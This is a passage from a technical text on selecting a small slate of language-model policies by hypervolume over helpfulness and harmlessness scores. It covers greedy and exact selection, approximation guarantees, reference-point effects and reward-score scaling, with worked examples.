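The recursion can also handle some extra conditions, such as requiring the slate to include both ends of the front. *PrototypeNAS* has a similar requirement, since it aims to show engineers the smallest network, the most accurate one and one to three in between. To force both ends of our front onto the slate, we allow only A as the starting policy and read the answer from E's row. The best slate of three is then A, C and E, with a hypervolume of 0.33 instead of the 0.37 for B, C and D. *PrototypeNAS* uses an evolutionary search that starts from 2,000 trial slates and runs for 10,000 generations. For two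 scores, the recursion would find the best slate with far less computation.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds the slate one policy at a time. It relies on the hypervolume contribution, which is what a set $S$ gains when we add policy $p$:

$$H(S \cup \{p\}) - H(S).$$

The steps are:

1. Start with an empty slate.
2. Compute the contribution of every remaining candidate to the current slate.
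3. Add the candidate with the largest contribution. If several tie, pick any of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has $k$ policies.

In the example, the contributions develop like this if we settle the tie between B and D in favour of B:

| Candidate | Empty slate | After C | After C and B | After C, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.06 | | |
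| C | 0.25 | | | |
| D | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 | |
| E | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Greedy selection picks C first because C has the largest rectangle. Adding B brings the total to 0.31, and adding D brings it to 0.37. A and E then add 0.02 each. Greedy selection matches the best possible hypervolume at every length except two, where it gets 0.31 and the best pair, B and D, gets 0.33. C is the best single choice because it sits in the middle. A pair does better with one policy on each side of the middle, but greedy selection can't remove C once it has been chosen.

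Recomputing the contributions after each addition is important. Suppose the pool also held a near-copy of C with scores (0.52, 0.48). Its own rectangle has an area of 0.2496, more than B's or D's, so ranking the candidates once by their own area would select C and its near-copy, which together cover only 0.26. Once C is on the slate, the near-copy's contribution falls to about 0.01 and greedy selection skips it. Kong and colleagues chose greedy selection partly because methods that score each candidate only once can pick policies that overlap heavily.

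The shortfall at two policies seems typical. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2016), in *Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection in Low Dimensions*, compared greedy slates with the best ones on artificial fronts of 10 to 100 points, some straight, some curved and some wavy. The greedy slate always had more than 89% of the best hypervolume. For a slate of ten from a straight front of a hundred points, it had a hypervolume of 0.4503, which is 99% of the best possible 0.4544. The percentage was most often lowest for slates of two, and greedy slates with at least half of the candidates were optimal or very nearly optimal. This is a slight disadvantage for our purpose, because a slate for people to compare is short.

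A simple way to improve the slate after greedy selection is to try swaps. The program replaces one policy on the slate with one from outside, keeps the change if the hypervolume rises, and stops when no swap helps. In the example, swapping C for D turns the greedy pair into the best pair. On larger problems, the swaps can still stop before reaching the best slate, but they never lower the hypervolume.

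### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection guarantees a slate with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible hypervolume. The proof relies on two properties of hypervolume.

Hypervolume is monotone, which means that adding a policy never lowers it. This is because adding a rectangle to a union can't make the union smaller.

Hypervolume is also submodular, which means that a policy adds no more to a set than to any smaller set contained in it. A policy adds the area of its rectangle that the set leaves uncovered. If $R$ contains every policy in $S$, then $R$ covers everything that $S$ covers, so it leaves no more of the new rectangle uncovered than $S$ does. In the table, A adds 0.04 to the slate with only C, but 0.02 to the slate with both B and C. The same argument works for volumes, with any number of scores.

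Now let $O$ be the best slate of $k$ policies, let $S$ be the greedy slate at some stage, and let $g$ be the gain from the next greedy step. Suppose we added all the policies in $O$ to $S$, one after another. By submodularity, each would add no more than its contribution to $S$ alone, and none of those contributions exceeds $g$, because greedy selection takes the largest. By monotonicity, the result is at least as large as $H(O)$. So

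$$H(O) \le H(S \cup O) \le H(S) + k g, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g \ge \frac{H(O) - H(S)}{k}.$$

Every step thus closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best slate. The gap starts at $H(O)$, and after $k$ steps it is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k H(O)$. This factor is always below $1/e$, which is about 0.37, so the greedy slate has at least 63% of the best slate's hypervolume.

The guarantee is somewhat better for short slates, because $1 - (1-1/k)^k$ is 75% for two policies, 70% for three and 67% for five. It also improves when the slate takes up most of the pool, since the greedy slate and the best slate must then share some policies. When four policies are chosen from five, the two slates share at least three, and a formula in the survey by Guerreiro and colleagues gives a guarantee of 81% instead of 68%.

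Even so, meeting the guarantee is weak evidence that a slate is good. In the example, the guarantee requires only 67% of 0.41, or about 0.28, and C and A alone already have 0.29. A slate of five could therefore meet it even if the last three policies added nothing. The test results are a much better reason to trust greedy selection than the theorem.

A developer can usually get a stronger guarantee for a particular slate, without knowing the best slate, by comparing its hypervolume with that of the whole pool, which no slate can exceed. The greedy slate of three has a hypervolume of 0.37 and all five policies together have 0.41, so the greedy slate has at least 90% of the best hypervolume possible with three policies.

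### Lazy greedy and removal

Most of the computation in greedy selection is recomputing contributions, and submodularity makes much of it unnecessary. A candidate's contribution can never rise as the slate grows, so its last computed value is an upper limit on its present value. Lazy greedy selection, published by Minoux in 1978, stores these values and recomputes only the highest one. If the new value is still at least as high as all the other stored values, no other candidate can have a higher contribution, so the program adds that candidate to the slate. Otherwise, the program stores the new value and repeats the check with the candidate that now has the highest value.

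After C and B are on the slate, the stored values are 0.06 for D and 0.04 for A and E. The program recomputes D's contribution, gets 0.06 again, and adds D without recomputing A or E. The previous step saved no recomputation, because the stored values for A and E were still the original 0.09, more than the 0.06 that B and D would each add.

Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang (2020), in *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets*, selected 100 points from pools of 5,000 to 20,000, with five, eight and ten scores. Lazy greedy selection took 91% to 99% less time than plain greedy selection. It took 34% to 96% less time than the fastest earlier greedy method for any number of scores, depending on the shape of the front and the size of the problem. It picks the same slate as plain greedy selection if both break ties the same way.

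Pools that large are common in engineering. *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang, 2021) mentions a car design problem with nine goals, in which one optimization run left about 20,000 candidates. To choose five language models from a hundred, a developer using the plain method needs to compute only 490 contributions, so the lazy version would save almost no computation.

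Greedy selection can also run in reverse, starting with all the candidates and repeatedly dropping the one whose removal reduces the hypervolume least. In the example, this removal-based version first drops A and E, which leaves B, C and D with a hypervolume of 0.37. It then drops C, because B and D cover most of C's rectangle, and arrives at the best pair. But if we want only one policy, it has to keep B or D, with 0.21, because it can't restore C, which alone would have given 0.25.

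Chen and colleagues write that removal usually does well in practice but has no approximation guarantee and can give an arbitrarily bad result. The survey by Guerreiro and colleagues reports a guarantee of $k/n$ of the best hypervolume. These claims are compatible because the first concerns the hypervolume that the slate leaves out, while the second concerns the hypervolume it keeps. Ordinary greedy selection can also leave out arbitrarily many times the smallest possible amount. The $k/n$ guarantee is nearly useless for a short slate, since it is only 5% for five policies out of a hundred. Removal also takes 95 steps in that case, compared with five for ordinary greedy selection. It makes more sense when the developer wants to keep nearly all the candidates.

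### How many policies to show

The best hypervolume for each slate length shows what one more policy would add:

| Policies | Best slate | Hypervolume | Gain | Share of the full 0.41 | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 0 |
| 2 | B, D | 0.33 | 0.08 | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 0.37 | 0.04 | 90% | 3 |
| 4 | B, C, D and either A or E | 0.39 | 0.02 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | All five | 0.41 | 0.02 | 100% | 10 |

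A slate of three policies looks sensible here, because a fourth would double the number of pairs to compare and add only 0.02 to the hypervolume. A gain that small could come from noise in the scores, so the developer should check it with the bootstrap.

However, there is rarely one obvious slate length. On a straight front with no gaps, running from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the best $k$ policies are evenly spaced and cover $k/(k+1)$ of the area under the front when the reference point is (0, 0). This is 50% for one policy, then 67%, 75%, 80% and 83% for two to five. The gains shrink smoothly, with no clear point at which to stop adding policies. The developer has to weigh them against the work of reviewing another policy and the patience of the people who will compare the policies.

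A policy that adds little hypervolume can also matter a lot to some stakeholders. Adding A to B, C and D increases hypervolume by only 0.02, but it raises the highest available harmlessness from 0.7 to 0.9. For stakeholders who care almost entirely about harmlessness, A may be the most important policy on the slate.

The people choosing may also ask for more options after seeing the first few. Greedy slates are nested, so a longer one keeps every policy from the shorter one, and earlier reviews and red-teaming of those policies remain useful. The best slates need not be nested. C is the best single policy but is missing from the best pair, then returns in the best slate of three. A developer who showed C first and then switched to the best pair would have to withdraw a policy people had already considered.

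This is a reason to use greedy selection even with two scores. The developer can often avoid its loss at the start by finding the best slate of the length that will be shown first, then extending that slate greedily. Starting from B and D, greedy selection adds C, which gives the best slate of three.

### Three or more scores

The exact recursion depends on putting the candidates in a single order, so that each new policy's contribution depends on only one neighbour. With a third score, such as honesty or humour, there is no such order, and a policy's contribution can depend on many other policies, possibly all of them.

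Bringmann, Cabello and Emmerich (2018) proved in *Maximum Volume Subset Selection for Anchored Boxes* that the problem is NP-hard with three scores. An algorithm that solved every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size would therefore make it possible to solve thousands of other problems within such a bound, which nobody knows how to do. They proved this by showing that hypervolume selection can encode the hard problem of choosing as many points as possible from part of a triangular grid without choosing two neighbours.

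The encoding has two layers of candidates. The boxes of the base-layer points form a kind of staircase, and these points contribute so much volume that the best slate always includes all of them. Each candidate in the other layer sticks out of the staircase by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and adds a volume of $3\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^3$. If two of these candidates are neighbours in the grid, their additions overlap in a tiny cube, and the slate loses that volume. The slate therefore reaches the full possible volume only if it contains no neighbours, so finding out whether such a slate exists answers the question about the grid.

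These hard cases need slates long enough to hold the whole base layer, but a slate for people to compare is short. The 66 weight combinations for three scores give about 8.9 million slates of five, and computing the volume of each takes at most 31 terms. An ordinary computer can easily do this, so NP-hardness doesn't rule out an exact answer for a pool of this size, though trying every slate becomes impractical with a thousand candidates.

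For larger problems, Bringmann and colleagues give an exact algorithm for three scores whose running time grows as $n^{O(\sqrt{k})}$, while trying every slate takes roughly $n^k$ steps. Branch-and-bound methods also save time by skipping groups of slates that can't beat the best one so far. But Guerreiro and colleagues report in their survey that one of these methods took 100 seconds to pick half the candidates from some sets of nearly a hundred with three scores. *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2020) notes that, apart from a few small special cases, researchers had applied exact methods only to problems with two or three scores.

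Bringmann and colleagues also give an approximation scheme, which is a method that gets within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best hypervolume. For $d$ scores its running time is

$$O\Big(n\, \varepsilon^{-d} \big(\log n + k + 2^{O(\varepsilon^{-2} \log (1/\varepsilon))^d}\big)\Big).$$

With $d$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, the running time grows only as $n(k + \log n)$, and the guarantee can be as close to 100% as we like. But the fixed part is enormous. For three scores and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it includes 2 raised to a power of about twelve million, if we take the hidden constant to be 1. The scheme is an important theoretical result, but it is impractical for a pool of language models.

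Greedy selection is the practical choice when there are three or more scores and too many candidates to try every slate. To choose five policies out of a thousand, it computes 4,990 contributions. In the 2016 tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, it picked 5,000 points out of 10,000 in about two seconds with three scores. On a curved front with 40 points and three scores, its slate of ten had 99.7% of the best hypervolume. It also suits methods that must select again in every round of training, such as that of Kong and colleagues.

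### Selecting from noisy scores

All these methods treat the measured scores as exact. Two papers from 2026 deal with selection when they are not.

*Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who scores and selects at the same time. In each round, the algorithm picks a slate of $k$ candidates and sees new, noisy scores for those candidates only. It adds a margin to each candidate's average score and selects greedily using these optimistic scores. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of scores a candidate has, so the algorithm favors candidates it has tested less. It also sets aside any candidate whose optimistic scores are no better than another candidate's pessimistic ones.

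They tested it on artificial fronts with 36 candidates, two scores, slates of three and 2,000 rounds. On a straight front, the slates in the last hundred rounds averaged a true hypervolume of 0.288, compared with 0.246 for the best competing method and 0.092 for random slates. The lead was much smaller on a front with two separate clusters, at 0.656 against 0.650. They also proved that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but they measure the shortfall against 63% of the best hypervolume, so the proof doesn't show that the algorithm finds the best slate.

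It is less clear that a language model developer would gain much. Gutowski and colleagues count the quality of the slate in every round, as a film recommender must, while a developer shows people only the final slate. Their 2,000 rounds produce 6,000 score pairs. Dividing these equally among the 36 candidates would give each about 167, with a standard error of only 0.004 at the noise level they use. Choosing the best slate after that would probably work just as well. The rule for setting candidates aside is still useful when scoring is expensive, since it saves prompts for the candidates that might make the slate.

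Trappler (2026), in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties*, looks for the set with the largest hypervolume on average over everything that is uncertain. For a single policy with uncertain scores $X$ and $Y$, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - r_x)(Y - r_y)\big] = (\mathbb{E}X - r_x)(\mathbb{E}Y - r_y) + \operatorname{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be too high or too low together. For a larger set, Trappler finds one such term for each policy, minus a similar term for each pair of neighbours. If the errors are uncorrelated and no policy ever dominates another, all these terms are zero. The average hypervolume then equals the hypervolume of the average scores, so selecting on averages is correct.

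The correction is tiny when the only uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For 200 prompts, a standard error of 0.018 on each score and a correlation of 0.5 give a covariance of about 0.00016, which is far too small to change the slate in our example. The dominance condition matters more, because it fails for near-identical policies.

Trappler's approach is more useful when the developer doesn't know what kind of prompts users will send, since the front can differ between kinds. The developer can put the scores on a common scale, compute a slate's hypervolume for each kind of prompt, and average the results, weighted by how likely each kind is. The recursion no longer works if the candidates' order changes between kinds. But an average of monotone submodular measures is also monotone and submodular, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee. With a small pool, the developer can still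 try every slate.

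## How slope, scale and reference point decide which policies are chosen

In the example with five policies, the best slate of three was B, C and D, which leaves out both the most harmless policy, A, and the most helpful one, E. The shape of the front, the scale of the scores and the reference point at (0, 0) produced this result, without anyone deciding to exclude A and E. A developer who changes the scale or the reference point can get a different slate from the same candidates.

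Most of the theory for two scores comes from *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009). The paper uses scores where lower is better, so its formulas appear here with the signs reversed.

### Three neighbours on the front

Suppose there are so many candidates that the front is a smooth curve, with harmlessness $y = f(x)$ at helpfulness $x$. The curve's steepness $s(x) = -f'(x)$ is the harmlessness lost per unit of helpfulness gained. If three neighbouring policies on the slate have helpfulness $x_{i-1}$, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, the area that only the middle policy covers is a rectangle of width $x_i - x_{i-1}$ and height $f(x_i) - f(x_{i+1})$.

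Now slide the policy along the front so that its helpfulness rises by a tiny amount $d$. The rectangle gets wider, which adds $d$ times its height. Its top also sinks by $s(x_i)\,d$, which removes that amount times its width. Nothing else in the covered region changes. On the best slate no slide can help, so the gain and the loss must be equal:

$$f(x_i) - f(x_{i+1}) = s(x_i)\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

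The same condition applies to each outermost policy, with the reference point in place of the missing neighbour, unless the policy is already at an end of the front.

On a straight front the steepness is constant, so the right-hand side is the harmlessness lost between the left neighbour and the policy. The left-hand side is the harmlessness lost between the policy and the right neighbour. The two sides are equal, so the best slate is evenly spaced, however steep the front is.

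On a curved front the spacing varies. Take the front $y = 1 - x^2$, which runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and gets steeper as helpfulness rises. With the reference point at (0, 0), solving the condition for three policies gives:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Width of own rectangle | Height of own rectangle | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.081 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
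| 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.074 |

As the front gets steeper, the steps in helpfulness get smaller and the steps in harmlessness get larger, while the areas stay nearly the same.

### Where the chosen policies cluster

For longer slates, Auger and colleagues describe the result as a density, which is the share of the slate per unit of helpfulness. The best slate leaves as little area as possible between its staircase and the front. Between two neighbours a small distance $g$ apart, the missing piece is roughly a triangle with base $g$ and height $s g$, so its area is $\tfrac12 s g^2$. If a slate of $k$ policies has density $\delta(x)$, then $g$ is about $1/(k\,\delta(x))$, and all the missing pieces together have an area of about

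$$\frac{1}{2k}\int \frac{s(x)}{\delta(x)}\,dx.$$

The density has to integrate to one, because it describes the whole slate. Under that constraint, the missing area is smallest when $s/\delta^2$ is the same everywhere, which gives

$$\delta(x) = \frac{\sqrt{s(x)}}{\int \sqrt{s(t)}\,dt}.$$

Auger and colleagues admit that the step from finite slates to a density is heuristic, but in their experiments, slates of 50 points on standard test fronts followed the predicted pattern. For a slate of three, the density is only a rough guide. On the front $y = 1 - x^2$, it gives helpfulness values of 0.30, 0.63 and 0.89, while the exact values with the reference point at (0, 0) are 0.34, 0.60 and 0.81.

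Suppose one part of the front is four times as steep as the rest, so that each gain in helpfulness there comes with four times the loss of harmlessness. The slate then has twice as many policies per unit of helpfulness in that part. Neighbouring policies there are half as far apart in helpfulness as elsewhere, but twice as far apart in harmlessness. This spacing is a compromise between equal steps in helpfulness, which would ignore steepness, and equal steps in harmlessness, which would need a density proportional to $s$ instead of $\sqrt{s}$.

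According to Auger and colleagues, the density of the chosen policies depends only on the front's slope, not on which way it bends. Researchers had previously disagreed about which policies hypervolume favours, with some expecting it to prefer fronts that bend one way, others the ends, and others an even spread. Auger and colleagues add that, measured along the curve, the policies are densest where it falls at 45 degrees. This is often near a "knee", the part of a front where moving either way gains little on one objective and loses a lot on the other. The location of the 45-degree point depends on the scale of the axes. Doubling every harmlessness score moves it, but the same policies are chosen because the slope doubles everywhere and the factor cancels in the formula for $\delta$.

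### What the reference point does to the ends

Moving the reference point has a simple effect. If we move it from (0, 0) to $(-a, -b)$, the hypervolume of a slate $S$ becomes

$$H(S) + a \cdot (\text{highest harmlessness on } S) + b \cdot (\text{highest helpfulness on } S) + ab.$$

The last term is the same for every slate. The other two are bonuses for the most harmless and the most helpful policy on the slate, and they grow as the reference point moves away. Lowering the reference point's helpfulness increases the bonus for harmlessness, not helpfulness. In the example, with a reference point at (−0.5, 0), the slates {A, B, D} and {A, C, D} tie. Both include the most harmless policy and leave out the most helpful one.

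If we lower both coordinates equally, the best slate of three changes from B, C, D to A, C, E:

| Reference point | Hypervolume of B, C, D | Hypervolume of A, C, E |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02) | 0.342 | 0.294 |
| (0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.32 | 1.48 |

At (−0.1, −0.1), four other slates also reach 0.52, so the choice there is arbitrary. Greedy selection switches at the same point in this example. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* (2025) examines how the reference point affects greedy selection on straight, curved and broken fronts, an effect that earlier studies had largely neglected.

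The reference point also changes the percentage of the full pool's hypervolume that a slate covers. B, C and D cover 90% from (0, 0), 85% from (−0.5, −0.5) and 97% from (−10, −10). The last figure is so high because most of the hypervolume from (−10, −10) is area that nearly every slate covers. Coverage percentages are comparable only if they use the same reference point.

Auger and colleagues give bounds that guarantee the end policies a place on any slate of two or more. For the most harmless policy, they ask when the leftmost policy on the slate would always gain by sliding further left. By the condition on neighbours, this happens when $s(x)(x - r_x)$ is larger than the drop in harmlessness to the next policy. That drop can't exceed $f(x) - f(x_{\max})$, so it is enough that

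$$r_x < \inf_x \left[\, x - \frac{f(x) - f(x_{\max})}{s(x)} \,\right].$$

The same argument at the other end guarantees the most helpful policy a place if

$$r_y < \inf_x \big[\, f(x) - s(x)\,(x - x_{\min}) \,\big].$$

On a straight front, both bounds lie one full range below the worst scores, which is further than most slates need because the bounds are derived for the worst possible position of the next policy. Brockhoff (2010), in *Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator for Problems With Linear Bi-Objective Fronts*, found the exact distance needed on straight fronts. The best slate of $k$ policies includes both ends of the front once the reference point is $1/(k-1)$ of the range below the worst scores, which is the full range for two policies, half of it for three and a quarter for five.

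Brockhoff's formula also explains the switch in the example. The line through A and E is extended in both directions until it meets the reference point's two coordinates. The $k$ points that divide this segment into $k+1$ equal parts are the best slate if they lie on the front. With the reference point at (0, 0), the segment runs from a helpfulness of 0 to 1, so the ideal slate of three has helpfulness values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The nearest candidates are B, C and D. With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), the ideal values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the outer two are exactly halfway between candidates. At (−0.3, −0.3), which is half the range below the worst scores, the ideal values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the helpfulness of A, C and E.

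### Rules of thumb

A common rule sets the reference point below the worst score on each axis by 10% of that axis's range. Lee and colleagues use it to compare the fronts of different alignment methods. In the example, both scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, so 10% of the range is 0.08 and the reference point is (0.02, 0.02). As the table shows, the slate with the largest hypervolume is then B, C and D, which leaves out both the most harmless and the most helpful policy.

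The rule suits the much longer lists of solutions that optimization researchers usually compare. On a straight front, a 10% margin is enough to include both ends once a list has eleven members. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* (2018), found studies that used margins of 0%, 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% on the same test problem. They recommend Brockhoff's $1/(k-1)$ instead, because at that distance every member of an evenly spaced set on a straight front contributes the same hypervolume. The end policies contribute less than the others if the margin is smaller, and more if it is larger.

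Their recommendation is better for a small set of policies, but it needs some care when the set has only two. On a straight front with no gaps, it would then choose just the two extremes, leaving a committee no moderate policy to consider.

The reference point matters more with a third score. Ishibuchi and colleagues placed 50 points on a flat triangular front. In the case that applies when higher scores are better, each corner is best on one score and worst on the other two. With the reference point at the worst scores, every chosen point lay inside the triangle. When they moved it further away by nine times the range of each score, all but one of the points lay on the edges, where at least one score is at its worst. Under their rule, for three scores and slates of three to five policies, the reference point sits one full range below the worst scores.

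### When no finite reference point is enough

On some smooth fronts, no finite reference point gets the end policies chosen. If the front is flat at the harmless end, a policy there can gain a little helpfulness while losing almost no harmlessness, so moving it slightly inwards always increases the hypervolume. The same is true at the helpful end if the front is vertical there. A quarter circle that bulges outwards meets both conditions, so neither end is chosen. *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2012) extends this result to hypervolumes that weight some regions more than others, and notes that the result is less restrictive in practice because a policy close to the end can still be chosen. It also proves that if the front is neither flat nor vertical at its ends, setting the reference point any fixed margin beyond them gets both ends chosen once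 the slate is long enough.

A real pool of policies is finite, so if the slate has at least two places, a distant enough reference point always brings in both the most helpful and the most harmless policy. But the reference point can have to be far outside the range of the scores. Suppose the three responses to the hacking prompt that Kong and colleagues scored were policies, with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (0.91, 0.18), (0.65, 0.74) and (0.30, 0.79). With the reference point at (0, 0), the best pair is the first two. If we lower both of its coordinates equally, the third policy, a bare refusal, joins the best pair only when they fall below about −3.6, on scales that run from 0 to 1. It then replaces the second policy, a refusal that pointed the user to legitimate resources.

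The GAPO results in the earlier table show the same sensitivity with real policies. With a 10% margin, the best slate of three consists of the two policies trained for a single score and the GAPO policy that divides by length. With a 5% margin, the other GAPO policy replaces the one trained only for helpfulness, although the two GAPO policies have similar scores. If the reference point is the starting model's scores of (2.33, 1.78), neither single-score policy adds any hypervolume, because each is worse than the starting model on one score. The reference point therefore decides whether stakeholders see a policy that refuses most prompts.

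### Stretching, shifting and bending a score

If every harmlessness score and the reference point's harmlessness value are multiplied by ten, every rectangle becomes ten times as tall. Every slate's hypervolume then grows tenfold, so the best slate stays the same. Adding a constant to every score and to the reference point leaves every hypervolume unchanged. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen stretched one axis of a curved front to 200 times its length in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, and the twelve points that together had the largest hypervolume kept their relative positions.

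Shifting all the scores can change which policies are chosen if the reference point stays fixed. In the example, adding 0.5 to every score while keeping the reference point at (0, 0) has the same effect as moving the reference point to (−0.5, −0.5) with the original scores, so the best slate changes to A, C and E.

A nonlinear change to a score can change the best slate even when the reference point is transformed the same way. Suppose we square every harmlessness score in the example. The five scores become 0.81, 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which keeps their ranking, and the reference point stays at (0, 0). The best slate of three is now A, B and C, with a hypervolume of 0.229 against 0.215 for B, C and D. Squaring widens the gap between A and B from 0.2 to 0.32 and narrows the gap between D and E from 0.2 to 0.08. This makes the front steeper at the harmless end, so the density formula puts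 more of the slate there. Taking square roots has the opposite effect, and the best slate becomes B, D and E.

The choice between these slates depends on how large each difference between policies is, so knowing only which of two policies is more harmless gives no reason to prefer one slate over another.

### Why reward-model scores have no natural scale

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. If the two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model predicts that a judge prefers the first with probability

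$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Predictions depend only on the differences between reward scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward score as the probability that a response is correct. Researchers who need a zero have to choose one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits scores of this kind to a language model's judgements of how severe various harms are, and sets the zero by making the scores add up to zero. A hypervolume measured from (0, 0) on raw reward scores therefore depends on where training happened to put the zero.

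The added constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because training compares only responses to the same prompt. This isn't a problem if every candidate answers the same prompts, since all the averages then shift by the same amount.

In the model, a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. These odds measure how reliably judges agree on a preference, not how much harm a response could do. Judges might agree almost unanimously that a polite refusal is better than a rude one, and a reward model would turn that into a large gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the scores can also perfectly fit a habit that the judges would not endorse on reflection, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats.

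Scores for different qualities may come from different kinds of model. Lee and colleagues take helpfulness and harmlessness scores from models trained on preferences, but humour scores from the raw output of a classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous. Developers also sometimes transform scores deliberately. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms the harmlessness score before training to discourage harmful responses more strongly. It tries several shapes for the transformation and keeps the one with the best average win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a sensible way to train a policy, but it doesn't make the scores a better scale for choosing a slate.

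### Measures with a plain meaning

One alternative is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's response to that of a fixed comparison model. A win rate of 0.5 means the policy does as well as the comparison model, so stakeholders can understand what the reference point means.

Win rates can also rank policies differently from average reward. Suppose the comparison model always scores 0. One policy scores 4 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, and another always scores 0.5. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a win rate of only 55%, compared with 62% for the second. The rankings differ because increasing an already large lead raises the average more than it raises the win rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that when a response faces many different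 opponents, the logarithm of its odds of winning is at least its reward score minus a constant, but the two need not be equal.

The choice of comparison model also changes the relative gaps between policies' win rates. Take three policies that always score 0, 1 and 2. Against a comparison model that scores 0, they win 50%, 73% and 88% of the time, so the gap between the first two policies is larger than the gap between the last two. Against a model that scores 3, they win 5%, 12% and 27% of the time, and the second gap is larger. The developer should choose a comparison model that people know, such as the version now in use, and keep it the same for every candidate.

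For harmlessness, the rate of harmful answers is easier to understand. It is the share of responses to a stated set of prompts that trained reviewers judge harmful, so a difference of 0.01 means one harmful answer per hundred. The developer has to say what counts as harmful and whether a mildly rude reply counts as much as instructions for a weapon. Estimating a low rate precisely also takes many prompts. If the true rate is 1%, reviewers would find about two harmful answers in a test with 200 prompts, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

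The scale used to measure harmlessness can decide whether the safest policy is chosen. Suppose three policies have win rates on helpfulness of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and give harmful answers 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. If we measure harmlessness as the share of answers that are not harmful, the scores are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the pair with the largest hypervolume from (0, 0) leaves out the safest policy. If we instead count each tenfold reduction in harmful answers as one step, the scores are 1, 2 and 3, and two pairs tie for the largest hypervolume, both of which include the safest policy. Friedrich and colleagues explain that ordinary hypervolume suits scores whose differences matter, while hypervolume on logarithmic axes suits scores whose ratios matter. For a service with millions of users, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is tens of thousands of harmful answers, so stakeholders should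 say which scale reflects their concern.

Using ranks instead of raw scores would avoid the problem of bending altogether. Lee and colleagues use a smoothed rank within each batch of responses to keep one reward's scale from dominating a training step. But when choosing a slate, a policy's rank depends on which other candidates are in the pool. Adding fifty near-copies of one policy would stretch that part of the front, so more of the slate would be chosen from it.

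### Checking how much the slate depends on these choices

Ishibuchi (2022) warns that different reference points can change which optimization algorithm comes out ahead in a comparison. A slate needs a check for the same reason, and with two scores the exact selection algorithm is fast enough to run many times. A developer can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a scale for each score on which equal steps matter about equally to the people concerned, and write down the reason.
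2. Choose the reference point for a stated reason. If it marks the least acceptable scores, such as those of the model now in use, policies that fall below it on either score add nothing. If the aim is to show the full range, a margin of $1/(k-1)$ of the range is a reasonable start. Record the actual numbers, because a rule based on the worst scores shifts whenever someone adds a bad candidate.
3. Repeat the selection with other scales and reference points that someone could reasonably defend.
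4. Report how often each policy is on the best slate, and how much hypervolume the proposed slate loses in the settings where another one wins.

For the example, we can combine three versions of the harmlessness score with three reference points. The margins are shares of the range below the worst scores, recomputed for each version. The best slates of three are:

| Harmlessness score | Reference point (0, 0) | 10% margin | 50% margin |
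|---|---|---|---|
| As given | B, C, D | B, C, D | A, C, E |
| Squared | A, B, C | B, C, D or B, C, E | A, B, E or A, C, E |
| Square root | B, D, E | B, C, D | A, C, E |

C is on the best slate in seven of the nine settings, and in an eighth if it wins the tie, so it is a safe choice. A and E appear together on the best slate in every setting with a 50% margin, and in no other setting. In this example, whether stakeholders see both extremes depends more on the reference point than on the bend in the score. If they need to see the most harmless policy, requiring A on the slate is simpler and more honest than searching for a reference point that brings it in.

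## Whose preferences the hypervolume represents

A set of policies chosen by hypervolume suits some people better than others, even though the formula contains only the policies' scores and a reference point. We can work out exactly which people it suits better.

### The chance of meeting a random demand

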